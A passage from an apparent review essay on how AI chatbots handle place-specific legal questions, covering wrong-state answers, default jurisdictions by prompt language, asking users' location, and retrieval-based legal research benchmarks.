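Even when the conclusion was right, the models often cited the wrong law. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of single-place questions correctly, but its citation score on them was only 60. Yang and colleagues combine accuracy and citation in a measure that gives a wrong answer 0 and a right answer its citation score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average on this measure across the three kinds of question, at 52 out of 100.

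They then gave models passages of law, found by a keyword search that first identified the place in the question and then looked through that place's laws. This improved the choice of answer in some settings but raised the combined score only a little. A model given the relevant law can still use it to support the wrong conclusion.

Further training on the test's own practice questions worked better. It substantially improved small models' citations, and some approached or overtook much larger commercial models on the combined score. This gain may not extend to other laws, because the small models may have practised on the same statutes they later had to cite in the test. Yang and colleagues made sure that no set of facts appeared in both the practice and the test questions, but they don't describe doing the same for legal issues, and each issue has seven sets of facts.

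### Questions that span several states

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared four AI products with human lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Three of the products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were built for lawyers, and the fourth was ChatGPT. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers' scores fell too, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds of question.

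The examples suggest that this drop comes from failures to find or cite the law, since none of them involves giving one state's rule as another's. On a question that required a survey of all 50 states, Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source instead of searching each state's law. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited too few authoritative sources. Citations make up 40% of the score, so a correct answer with weak sources loses many points.

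The lawyers' lower scores suggest that the questions were harder. With only 14 questions, a few bad answers could also account for much of the gap, and ChatGPT's exception may be partly luck. The products date from July 2025, so newer versions may behave differently. The prompts also told each product which jurisdiction to search, so the test leaves out errors that begin when a model has to infer the place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that this inference depends on the language of the question.

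### Counting wrong-state answers

A researcher can count conflation directly only by comparing each wrong answer with the rules of other places. Most tests don't allow this. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), for example, covers food benefits whose rules vary by state, and the best model scored 77% in October 2026. The benchmark marks answers against a list of expected points, so a wrong income limit loses the mark whether it is another state's limit or matches no state's.

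Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, chose questions with numerical answers for this reason. They concern Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose income limits differ by state. Feng asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, 153 questions in all. Neither model could search the web or reason at length before answering. Feng asked each question twice and counted an error only if the model gave the same wrong number both times.

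GPT gave another state's current limit for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude did so for 10. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level. The table sorts all the repeated errors by what the wrong number matched.

| The wrong number matched | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Another state's current limit | 25 | 10 |
| The same state's limit in an earlier year | 16 | 22 |
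| A common federal figure | 6 | 8 |
| None of these | 15 | 11 |
| Total | 62 | 51 |

The number of conflations depends heavily on whether an answer is first checked against the asked state's own past figures. Claude gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018. Feng counts an answer like this as outdated, and attributes an answer to another state only when the asked state's own records since 2018 don't explain the number. Without that rule, the counts would be 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude. A stricter rule that also excludes any other figure in the asked state's entries in the official data book lowers them to 15 and 8. Looking only for matches with other states would therefore have overstated Claude's conflation several times over.

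Some of the remaining matches are probably coincidences. Across the states, each of the three limits has 30 to 36 different values. An answer can match a value with or without a standard 5-point allowance, so as many as 60 or 70 numbers would count as a match. A model that guessed a plausible number would often hit one of them. Feng acknowledges that a match doesn't prove that the model recalled another state's rule, but doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

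Feng also looked for signs of overshadowing. If a model knows a limit that only one state has, it might wrongly give that number for other states more often than it gives its other answers. Neither model showed a statistically significant effect (p = 0.41 and 0.66). Only 35 states had a unique limit to test, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The result also doesn't rule out conflation between particular pairs of states.

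Data protection law provides a sharper test of whether models substitute a famous law for an obscure one, because the EU's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's law cover much of the same ground. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* asked which article of the Saudi law grants rights that exist only in the GDPR, such as the right to take one's data to another company. If models were substituting the GDPR for the Saudi law, they should have given the GDPR's article numbers, but none of the 15 answers did. The sample is small, and even if the true rate of this error were 10%, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none.

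Most of the models' wrong citations used article numbers that exist in the Saudi law. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. Some articles recurred, and Article 13 was the wrong answer 12 times. This could be a more local form of overshadowing, in which the models cite a well-known article instead of others in the same law. The models also confused levels of Saudi law. When asked which article of the statute sets a deadline that exists only in the regulations, they named an article in six of nine answers.

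The answers that Curran and colleagues collected include a similar mistake. Asked about a defendant who runs away before a court date in Sydney, a model cited a section of a New South Wales act on the administration of sentences. The section is real and comes from the right state, but it deals with offenders who challenge the loss of parole or a similar order.

Conflation happens, but it is probably not the main reason models get local rules wrong. In Feng's test, it accounts for 24% to 40% of GPT's repeated errors and 16% to 20% of Claude's, depending on how strictly one counts. Excluding coincidental matches would lower these figures. Claude gave outdated limits about twice as often as it gave other states' limits. Letting the models reason first might also change these results, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts they have stored.

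No comparable count exists for tenancy or employment law. Someone could produce one from Curran and colleagues' graded answers by checking each wrong summary for Sydney against the laws of London, Los Angeles and the other Australian states. The raw responses from Yang and colleagues' test would show how many of GPT-5.6's 302 failures contain a conclusion from the wrong place and how many contain no readable answer.

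## Which place a model assumes when none is named

The tests of conflation described so far named the places they were about, but real users often leave this out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers had put to an AI research tool and then reworded. In 176 cases, the final version added information to the first, and in 45% of these the addition was the question's scope, such as the time, place or population. A tenant who asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit may not know that the answer depends on where the flat is.

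The chance that such a tenant gets a usable answer is a sum over the places the model might assume:

P(usable) = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

Here aⱼ is the chance that the model assumes place j, and fⱼ is the chance that an answer assuming place j is correct for the user's place. Better knowledge of place j's law raises fⱼ only if the user's place has the same rule.

Take a tenant in Manchester who asks about a deposit. In England and Wales, the landlord must return it within 10 days of the two sides agreeing on the amount, according to the UK government's *Tenancy deposit protection*. Suppose the model knows every deposit law in the world perfectly. It assumes a US state 70% of the time and England 20% of the time, and otherwise gives a general answer without a deadline. Then

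P(usable) = 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.20

The first term is zero because an answer such as California's "21 days after you move out" gives the wrong number of days and counts them from the wrong event. A model that always assumed England, but got English law right 80% of the time, would be right four times as often.

Assuming "Britain" isn't precise enough either, because the English rule doesn't apply in Scotland. A Scottish tenant whose landlord does nothing can ask the deposit scheme for the money. The scheme then returns all of it within 30 days unless the landlord wants to make deductions, according to mygov.scot's *Getting your tenancy deposit back when you move out*.

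Early chatbots often applied the wrong country's law when the user didn't name a country. In 2023, Ryan and Hardie, in *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, put six typical questions from a British law clinic to four chatbots without naming a country. GPT-4 first answered three of them under American law. The chatbots often didn't make this obvious, according to a summary from The Open University, where Ryan and Hardie work. When they then asked whether any English law covered the problem, GPT-4 could supply English rules it had left out at first. For a woman who had lost her job because she was pregnant, it gave the three-month time limit and the compulsory first step of conciliation, and it earned full marks for accuracy.

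Missing details also distort tests of what models know. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) found that 16% to more than 50% of questions in several widely used benchmarks were underspecified. Models scored higher when the researchers added the missing details without changing the answer key.

### Sixty prompts without a place

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh of Brown University measured which country language models assume. They wrote 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. Each phrase had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. They tested seven models, four from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese developers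 (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

Every model received every phrase under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. The first had no system prompt, the second asked for a direct and concise answer, and the third demanded a single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written what, labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it mainly used. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 125, or 83.3%. Kappa was 0.78 for the full set of labels and 0.72 for whether an answer used a single country's rules at all. The table gives percentages for the seven models combined.

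| Instruction | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's | Several places | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
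| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the models had to give one answer, they used US rules for 74.5% of English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of Chinese ones. Few users demand a single answer, so the 74.5% figure doesn't describe ordinary chats. When the models didn't have to choose, more than 70% of their English answers compared several places or stayed general. In Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules under every instruction.

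The results are worst for people whose language doesn't match their country. A Chinese speaker living in the United States would have received US rules in only 1–2% of answers, depending on the instruction. With no instruction, an English speaker in Britain would have received British rules alone in at most 1.2% of answers, and that assumes every answer in the "another country" column was about Britain. A usable answer would most likely have been among the 46.2% that covered several places, but Wang and Suresh don't report how many of those included Britain.

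The prompt's language mattered more than the developer's home country. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese-developed models used US rules for 81.1% of English prompts, and the US-developed models for 69.6%. All seven models showed the same pattern under all three instructions, although its strength varied. Across the three instructions, Gemini 3 Flash used US rules for 54% of English prompts and GPT-5.4 for 25%.

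Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they tested only two languages and that their prompts were short and artificial, unlike the longer conversations of people seeking help. They didn't observe any users, so they can't tell whether people notice when a model gives them the wrong country's rules. The labels have no category for responses that ask where the user is, so the study doesn't show how often models asked.

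The prompts may have contained clues to the place. The English ones mention "labor unions", which a British writer would call trade unions, and the Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore come from spelling or script. Real questions contain such clues too, and they can help a model infer, for example, that a tenant who writes "flat" and "letting agent" is probably not in California.

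### Possible causes

Wang and Suresh's design can't identify the cause, but they suggest several possible causes. In pretraining data, English phrases about unemployment insurance appear mostly near the names of American agencies, and Chinese ones mostly near mainland institutions, so when a question names no country, its language is the best available clue to what comes next. Post-training could add to this if many of the people who rate answers are American and find answers about American rules more helpful. Companies may also add hidden instructions or location settings to the services researchers use to access the models.

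Hidden settings can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Suresh ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines, where no company could add to the prompt, and saw the same pattern as in the other models. To test the remaining four, researchers could send the same prompts from servers in several countries and see whether the assumed place changes.

To tell whether a model's default country comes from its training text or from raters' habits, researchers need a model whose developer has released both the pretrained and post-trained versions. If the pretrained version already continues a sentence about unemployment insurance with American agencies, the raters didn't create that default, though they may have strengthened it. Languages that several countries share would provide another test. If the amount of training text determines the default, questions in Portuguese should get Brazil's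 rules more often than Portugal's, and an Austrian who writes in German should usually get Germany's. Testing Spanish would also be of practical use, because many Spanish speakers need to know the voting rules of a US state. Repeating the original prompts with British spelling and traditional Chinese characters would show how much those clues contributed.

### Asking where the user is

The most direct remedy is for the model to ask where the user is. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A good reply explains the usual steps for requesting a repair, then asks for the tenant's location and the date of the notice before giving any deadline. The paper marks down replies that give one deadline for every place, as well as those that flatly refuse to discuss housing law.

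Asking users where they live helps more when the model is less able to guess. For the tenant in Manchester, asking would raise the chance of a usable answer from 20% to 90%, assuming the model knows the law perfectly and one user in ten gives up instead of replying. But on a Californian tenants' website where 95% of visitors rent in California, asking everyone would raise the chance by at most 5 points, and every visitor would have to send an extra message. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the choice this way, as a tradeoff between the burden of a question and the better decisions its answer allows. A general chatbot with users all over the world is usually closer to the Manchester case.

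Even so, models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, some because they left out the region. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they simply had to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less when given relevant passages, which is a concern for chatbots that search the web. The models were old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, but Wen and colleagues found much the same in three research agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

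There is good evidence that asking helps in other tasks. Huang (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, removed details such as time and location from 518 real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu. Every model tested got better search results after asking one question, and two or three questions helped further, although many systems asked too much. For AI agents given an incomplete or ambiguous goal, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points but require more computation. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, excess questions can demand effort from the user without improving the result.

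These gains may be smaller for a chatbot with human users. Huang and *Asking What Matters* used simulated users, who don't get annoyed or leave, and the figure from *AM-Bench* is an estimate. But most people can name their city or state more easily than they can specify a software project.

Even an easy question about their location is too much for some users. The Verge reported in December 2025 that several chatbots had directed a reporter in London to US crisis lines, and that some had asked for a location so they could find local help. The article includes a warning that people in acute distress may give up if they have to find the right help themselves. These users need a local number in the first reply, or at least a list of numbers by country.

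Asking users where they live also raises privacy concerns. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), an immigration expert objected that a chatbot had put the user at risk by asking for sensitive information without any confidentiality protection. Naming a state reveals little and is enough for many questions about deposits, but users asking about a city's rent rules have to name the city. The location may also be only one of several missing facts. A foreclosure expert in the same audit considered the homeowner's finances the most important thing to find out.

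*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that makes users select their location before it answers anything, which prevents the model from silently assuming one. The system then offers multiple-choice questions about other missing facts, which take less effort to answer than typing. Requiring a location suits a legal service better than a general chatbot, where most questions don't depend on location.

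### Remedies that don't need a reply

Stating the assumed place first adds one line for the user to read. The tenant in Manchester can see the problem at once if the answer begins "In California", but this only helps if the tenant writes back. If half of the tenants who got a US answer wrote back, the chance of a usable answer in the earlier example would rise from 20% to 55%.

Wen and colleagues' results seem to count against this remedy. In three of four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. But Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the most serious gaps, which could explain the larger loss. The scores also covered only the agent's answer, so no user had a chance to correct the assumption. Correcting it takes much more work after a long research report than after a two-line answer about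 a deposit.

**Using location data** requires no effort from the user. A chatbot can usually estimate the country from the user's internet address, but rules often differ within a country. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools from a UK location. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that the tools commonly missed that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. The article doesn't establish whether the tools used the location at all, since some questions mentioned British institutions, which could also have revealed the country. It advises users to specify whether they mean England and Wales or Scotland.

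More precise data would reveal more about the user to the company but could still lead to the wrong law. The deposit rule depends on where the flat is, and the user may be somewhere else. They may be a student who has gone home for the summer, or a daughter helping her mother in another country.

**Listing several places** works when there are few candidates. A British tenant can find the right line in an answer that covers England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. An answer that covers 50 US states is too long for most people to read on a phone, and a shorter list leaves some users out. Wang and Suresh recommend a brief comparison only when the system must answer before it knows the place. An answer that says only that rules vary is a hedge.

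The remedies can also be combined. A chatbot could use the internet address to guess that the user is in England, begin its answer with "For a flat in England or Wales", and end by asking where the flat is if that's wrong. Users whose location it guessed correctly would lose almost no time, and the others would need one more message. A trial could assign real tenants to either this version or one that asks first, and check how many in each group end up with the right deadline.

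## What looking up the law repairs and what it leaves

Once a model knows where a flat is, it can look up the deposit rule instead of relying on what it learned in pretraining. This could fix several of the errors described so far, since Wyoming's statute is as easy to read as California's and a current database has this year's deadline. But retrieval is a chain of steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer. For a tenant in New York City, the steps might be:

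1. Identify the place. The flat is in New York, so that state's law applies.
2. Find the provision. The deadline is in section 7-108 or 7-107, among thousands of other sections.
3. Take the version in force. Section 7-107 had no 14-day limit until November 2025.
4. Read the exceptions. Section 7-108 doesn't cover rent-stabilized flats, so a tenant in one needs section 7-107.
5. Tie the result to the question. The tenant moved out 16 days ago and has received no itemised statement, so the landlord has lost the right to keep any of the deposit.

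If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real failures aren't independent, and a system can reach the right answer by luck, but the calculation shows how quickly small error rates build up.

### How much retrieval adds

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a 200-page comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho of Stanford University turned the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a set of questions such as whether claimants in a given state can have income tax withheld from their benefits. They tested models from 2024 on the yes/no questions, with and without retrieval. The retrieval system compared each question with passages of state unemployment law and gave the model the sections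 containing the five closest matches.

Retrieval raised the average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.67. Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.81, so the models overlooked far fewer provisions. Precision rose only from 0.45 to 0.57, leaving 43% of their "yes" answers wrong. The average overstates the gain for two of the three models tested with and without retrieval, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, whose F1 scores rose from about 0.55 to 0.67. The third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rarely answered "yes" without retrieval, and its score rose from 0.18 to 0.64.

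Less populous states tended to gain more (r = −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier). F1 rose by 0.30 for Idaho but by only 0.05 for California. This is consistent with models learning less about less populous states in pretraining and so gaining more from reading their laws. But at r = −0.40, population explains only 16% of the variation in gains, and none of 2,970 other measures of state policy and institutions predicted the gain once Hariri and Ho corrected for the number of tests.

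Retrieval didn't narrow the gap between states either. F1 ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi without retrieval, and from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas with it. There are only about 30 questions per state, so some of the spread is noise.

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), Zheng, Guha and colleagues found a similar gain in housing law. They turned a database of state eviction laws into 6,853 yes/no questions. GPT-4o mini answered 48% correctly without any statute, 72% with text retrieved by a search program, and 78% with the correct statute. A perfect search would therefore have added only 6 points and still left 22% of the answers wrong.

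Another result from the same experiment makes it less clear why retrieval helped. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini a passage in which an older model, GPT-3.5, had reasoned about which legal rules might apply. Accuracy rose to 69%, almost as high as with retrieval, although the passage contained no retrieved law. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5's reasoning and the best search program both brought accuracy to 70%. Much of the apparent gain from retrieval may therefore come from giving the model some legal reasoning to build on. Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts is consistent with this. A fairer test would let the model reason at length both with and without the statute.

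### Finding the right law

Zheng and colleagues told the search program which state each question was about, so their scores don't include errors in identifying the state. Most search programs rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question, and states' laws on the same subject resemble one another. A program that searches all 50 states at once can therefore easily return the wrong state's law. Once the system knows the state, filtering by it is a simple fix.

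Even within one state, finding the right statute is hard because people with legal problems use different words from legislatures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in wording between a housing question and the statute that answers it was 0.09, compared with 0.27 for a standard set of general questions and their source passages. The best search program put at least one relevant statute in its top ten results for 69% of questions, and all the relevant statutes for only 39%. A keyword search found at least one relevant statute for 41% of questions, which rose to 51% when a language model first worked out which legal rule might apply and added that to the search.

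A model can also mistake a failed search for the absence of a law. Hariri and Ho asked models to name the most relevant of the retrieved sections, or none, and suggested answering "no" if none seemed relevant. The models chose "none" almost a fifth of the time, and in those cases they missed 88% of the provisions that did exist (a recall of 0.12). It would have been safer to tell users that the search had found no such rule than that no such rule existed.

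Products built for lawyers have had the same problems. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products on 202 questions in the spring of 2024, after the makers had advertised that retrieval nearly eliminated hallucination. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

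The products failed at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. For each product, between 23% and 38% of hallucinated answers resulted partly from law that didn't apply, either because it came from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, or because a later decision had overruled it.

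### Old versions and exceptions

An up-to-date legal code still contains expired rules. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Vermont's section on extended unemployment benefits. One paragraph requires claimants to have earned at least one and a half times their best quarter's wages, but only for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993. The next paragraph contains the test that replaced it. A system can find the right section of the current code and still take its answer from the wrong paragraph.

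The same paper tested STARA, a research system from Stanford, on LaborBench, and STARA made this kind of mistake. For Michigan, it gave a benefit calculation that applies only to benefit years before October 2000. The mistake is partly due to LaborBench's questions, which don't specify whether an expired rule that remains in the code should count. Someone with an old claim may need the expired rule.

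Court decisions cause a similar problem, since documents can go on describing a law after a court has struck it down. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspect that the tool hides citations to overruled cases, which would remove the user's best chance of noticing the error.

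A system that looks up a law can still misread its exceptions. Utah's law on overpaid benefits bars the state from recovering its legal fees if the overpayment was the department's own mistake, but another subsection requires people to repay the money regardless of fault. A claimant told only that the state "may not recover" after its own mistake could wrongly conclude that they owe nothing.

### From the right section to the right answer

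Hariri and Ho checked 30 LaborBench answers by hand. The search retrieved the right section in 93% of cases, but the model cited it in only 73%. When it did, its answer was correct 79% of the time, so about 58% of answers (73% × 79%) had both the right citation and the right conclusion. With only 30 answers, the true rate of correct citations could be from about 56% to 86%. Still, the search seems to have been more reliable than the model's use of the results, perhaps because the search covered only unemployment law.

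A model can misread a statute even when it has the text, as Gemini did when answering a question about Colorado. Under one federal test, a business counts as an employer if it employed someone on at least 20 days in a year, each in a different week. Colorado's wording is almost the same. Gemini read Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, and wrongly concluded that the thresholds differ. The Labor Department's table calls the federal test the "20 Weeks/$1,500 Rule", which may have contributed to the mistake.

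Asking the models to reason step by step and cite a source barely helped, raising the average F1 score from 0.665 to 0.671. Yang and colleagues also found a small gain from retrieval across three legal systems. The models tested were small or inexpensive ones from 2024, however, and newer models read long legal texts better.

### Survey tools and a faulty answer key

Westlaw and Lexis+ now sell AI tools that compare the law on a question across all 50 states. Afane and colleagues tested both tools and STARA on 1,647 LaborBench questions. Before STARA decides whether a section is relevant, it attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that the section depends on. This takes about four minutes per question for each state. The table compares the three with standard retrieval, for which it uses Hariri and Ho's averages, and with a program that always gives the same answer.

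| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 42% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Always "no" | 58% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Westlaw | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, corrected key | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The "always" rows are calculated from the other figures. For every 100 questions whose answer in the key is "yes", Westlaw answered "yes" to 91 and missed 9. Only half of its "yes" answers were right, so it also wrongly answered "yes" to 91 other questions. Its errors therefore total 100, the same as the number of questions whose right answer is "yes". Westlaw was wrong on 42% of all questions, so "yes" must be the right answer to about 42% of them. The figures for Lexis+ and STARA give nearly the same share.

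Westlaw's tool was no more accurate than a program that always answers "no", and its F1 score was only slightly better than that of a program that always answers "yes". Afane and colleagues report a higher F1 for always answering "yes", giving 0.67 in their table and 0.73 in their text. The 0.67 would be right if half the correct answers were "yes", which is roughly the case after they corrected the answer key. Standard retrieval only matches that 0.67, and both commercial tools score lower.

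Westlaw accepts questions of at most 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. On a set of 24 questions, Lexis+'s accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. That is encouraging for tenants and claimants, who usually need only one state's law, but 24 questions are too few to be sure of the improvement.

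The correction began when the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes. STARA had answered "yes" to 181 questions where the Labor Department's survey implied "no". In 135 of these, the law existed and the department's lawyers had left it out. In another 44, STARA had reasoned incorrectly, and in the last two it had cited the wrong state's law. Many of the omissions concerned when a state may let people keep overpaid benefits. For California, the survey lists financial hardship as the only grounds for a waiver, but the state's code also allows one on grounds of fairness or if the employer induced the overpayment.

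People also confuse states. An appendix to the paper reproduces a rule on part-time work and labels it as Colorado's, but the numbering doesn't match the Colorado subsection it describes, and the legislative history appears to be Connecticut's.

The corrected 92% can't be compared directly with the other scores, because the researchers fully rechecked only STARA's apparent errors. Westlaw had 596 apparent false positives and Lexis+ had 97, and some of those must have been right too. But even if Westlaw had answered "yes" to all 135 corrected items, its accuracy would be about 66%, and Lexis+ could have reached 68% at most. Both are well below STARA's uncorrected 83%, so STARA would still lead after these corrections. A full review of the other tools' answers might turn up more omissions, but in three questions that the researchers checked for every system, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent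 false positives proved right.

The department's survey would score about 92% against the corrected key, since it was wrong on 135 of 1,647 questions. By that measure, STARA did about as well as a team of specialist lawyers, in days instead of months. Both scores are probably too high, because the researchers didn't systematically recheck questions where STARA and the department agreed that no provision existed. A law that both missed still counts as a correct "no". Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA, which is a reason for an independent review of the 135 corrections.

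### Research agents in late 2026

Newer systems include research agents, which are models that choose what to search for, read the results, and search again. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such agents on 413 US law questions written by practising lawyers. Each question has a list of required points, about nine on average, and an answer passes only if it includes every point and its citations check out.

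Search tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 8.7% to 42.9%. With partial credit for partly correct answers, its score rose from 63% to 85%, so most of its failed answers with tools got much of the law right but missed something the lawyers considered necessary. Across all the agents, 4.3% of answers included every required point but failed because a cited link was broken or led to something else.

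Scores have risen since then. On 5 November 2026, the online leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 55.8%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.3% each. It uses 208 of the questions, so the leader is ahead by one question. Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06 for the same score. Good legal research may therefore soon be cheap enough for a free chatbot.

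Combining several sources of law remains the hardest part. The models on the leaderboard had an average pass rate of 28.4% overall, but only 20.7% on questions that require reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions or the laws of different states. The pass rate was 27.3% on questions that depend on whether a rule is still in force, a smaller drop than the expired statutes in LaborBench might suggest. One reason may be that, whenever the law might change, Drozdov and colleagues gave the date for which the answer should hold.

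A 56% pass rate doesn't mean a tenant would get a wrong answer 44% of the time, because the benchmark consists of lawyers' questions, often with a page of facts, and housing isn't one of its eight areas of law. One public example concerns a trucking company whose refrigerated trailers broke down shortly before their manufacturer went bankrupt. A question about a single deadline is much easier, and the States United tests of voter questions, described earlier, suggest that chatbots with web search now make few factual errors on such questions.

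Lawyers also make mistakes under test conditions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products in VLAIR, the 2025 study that compared them with lawyers, matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Westlaw and Lexis+ were not among the four products, so the result doesn't conflict with their poor scores on LaborBench.

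### Law that is hard to look up

Retrieval can't supply a rule that isn't in the collection it searches. Hariri and Ho assembled the statutes of all 50 states but the regulations of only 45. They took both from Justia, a free legal website, because the states publish their codes in many different formats. Zheng and colleagues also used Justia and warn that its coverage of state law is incomplete. They matched 6,853 housing questions to a statute but set others aside because they couldn't find the supporting law in the collection.

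Neither collection includes city ordinances, so these tests don't measure how well retrieval works for a rule that only one city has. This is a serious gap for tenants, since rent limits and interest on deposits can depend on the city. Cities probably vary even more than states in how they publish their rules. STARA's developers had earlier tested it on a list of city commissions, which suggests the problem can be solved, but someone has to collect each city's rules and keep them current. A useful next test would be to ask chatbots with web search questions that city rent boards have already answered, and check whether they find the right ordinance.

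Some rules aren't in any statute or ordinance. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule that lets people claim unemployment benefits while looking only for part-time work is in regulations or agency policy. The Labor Department's lawyers marked such rules in their survey. STARA searched only statutes for this test, so it missed them. A chatbot with the same limitation could tell a parent in Utah who can work only mornings that they don't qualify, and the parent might never apply.

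## Rules that change or are disputed: tests on US voting rules in 2026

US states change their voting rules often, sometimes only months before an election. A chatbot that looks up the right state may still find the rules from the last election. Sometimes a court is still deciding whether a rule is valid, and sometimes the rule is clear but people spread false claims about it. Each of these situations calls for a different kind of answer.

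*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested how six AI models handle all three. The institute researches extremism and online manipulation.

### A changed rule, a rule in court and a false claim

When election staff in Arizona can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it. The limit used to be five business days for any election with a federal office on the ballot, but a temporary law cut it to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November. A voter who followed the old rule would have expected to have until Tuesday 10 November and could have lost their vote. A correct answer gives the current deadline and names the election it applies to. Because the law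 is temporary, the old deadline could return for later elections, which would make the outdated answer correct again.

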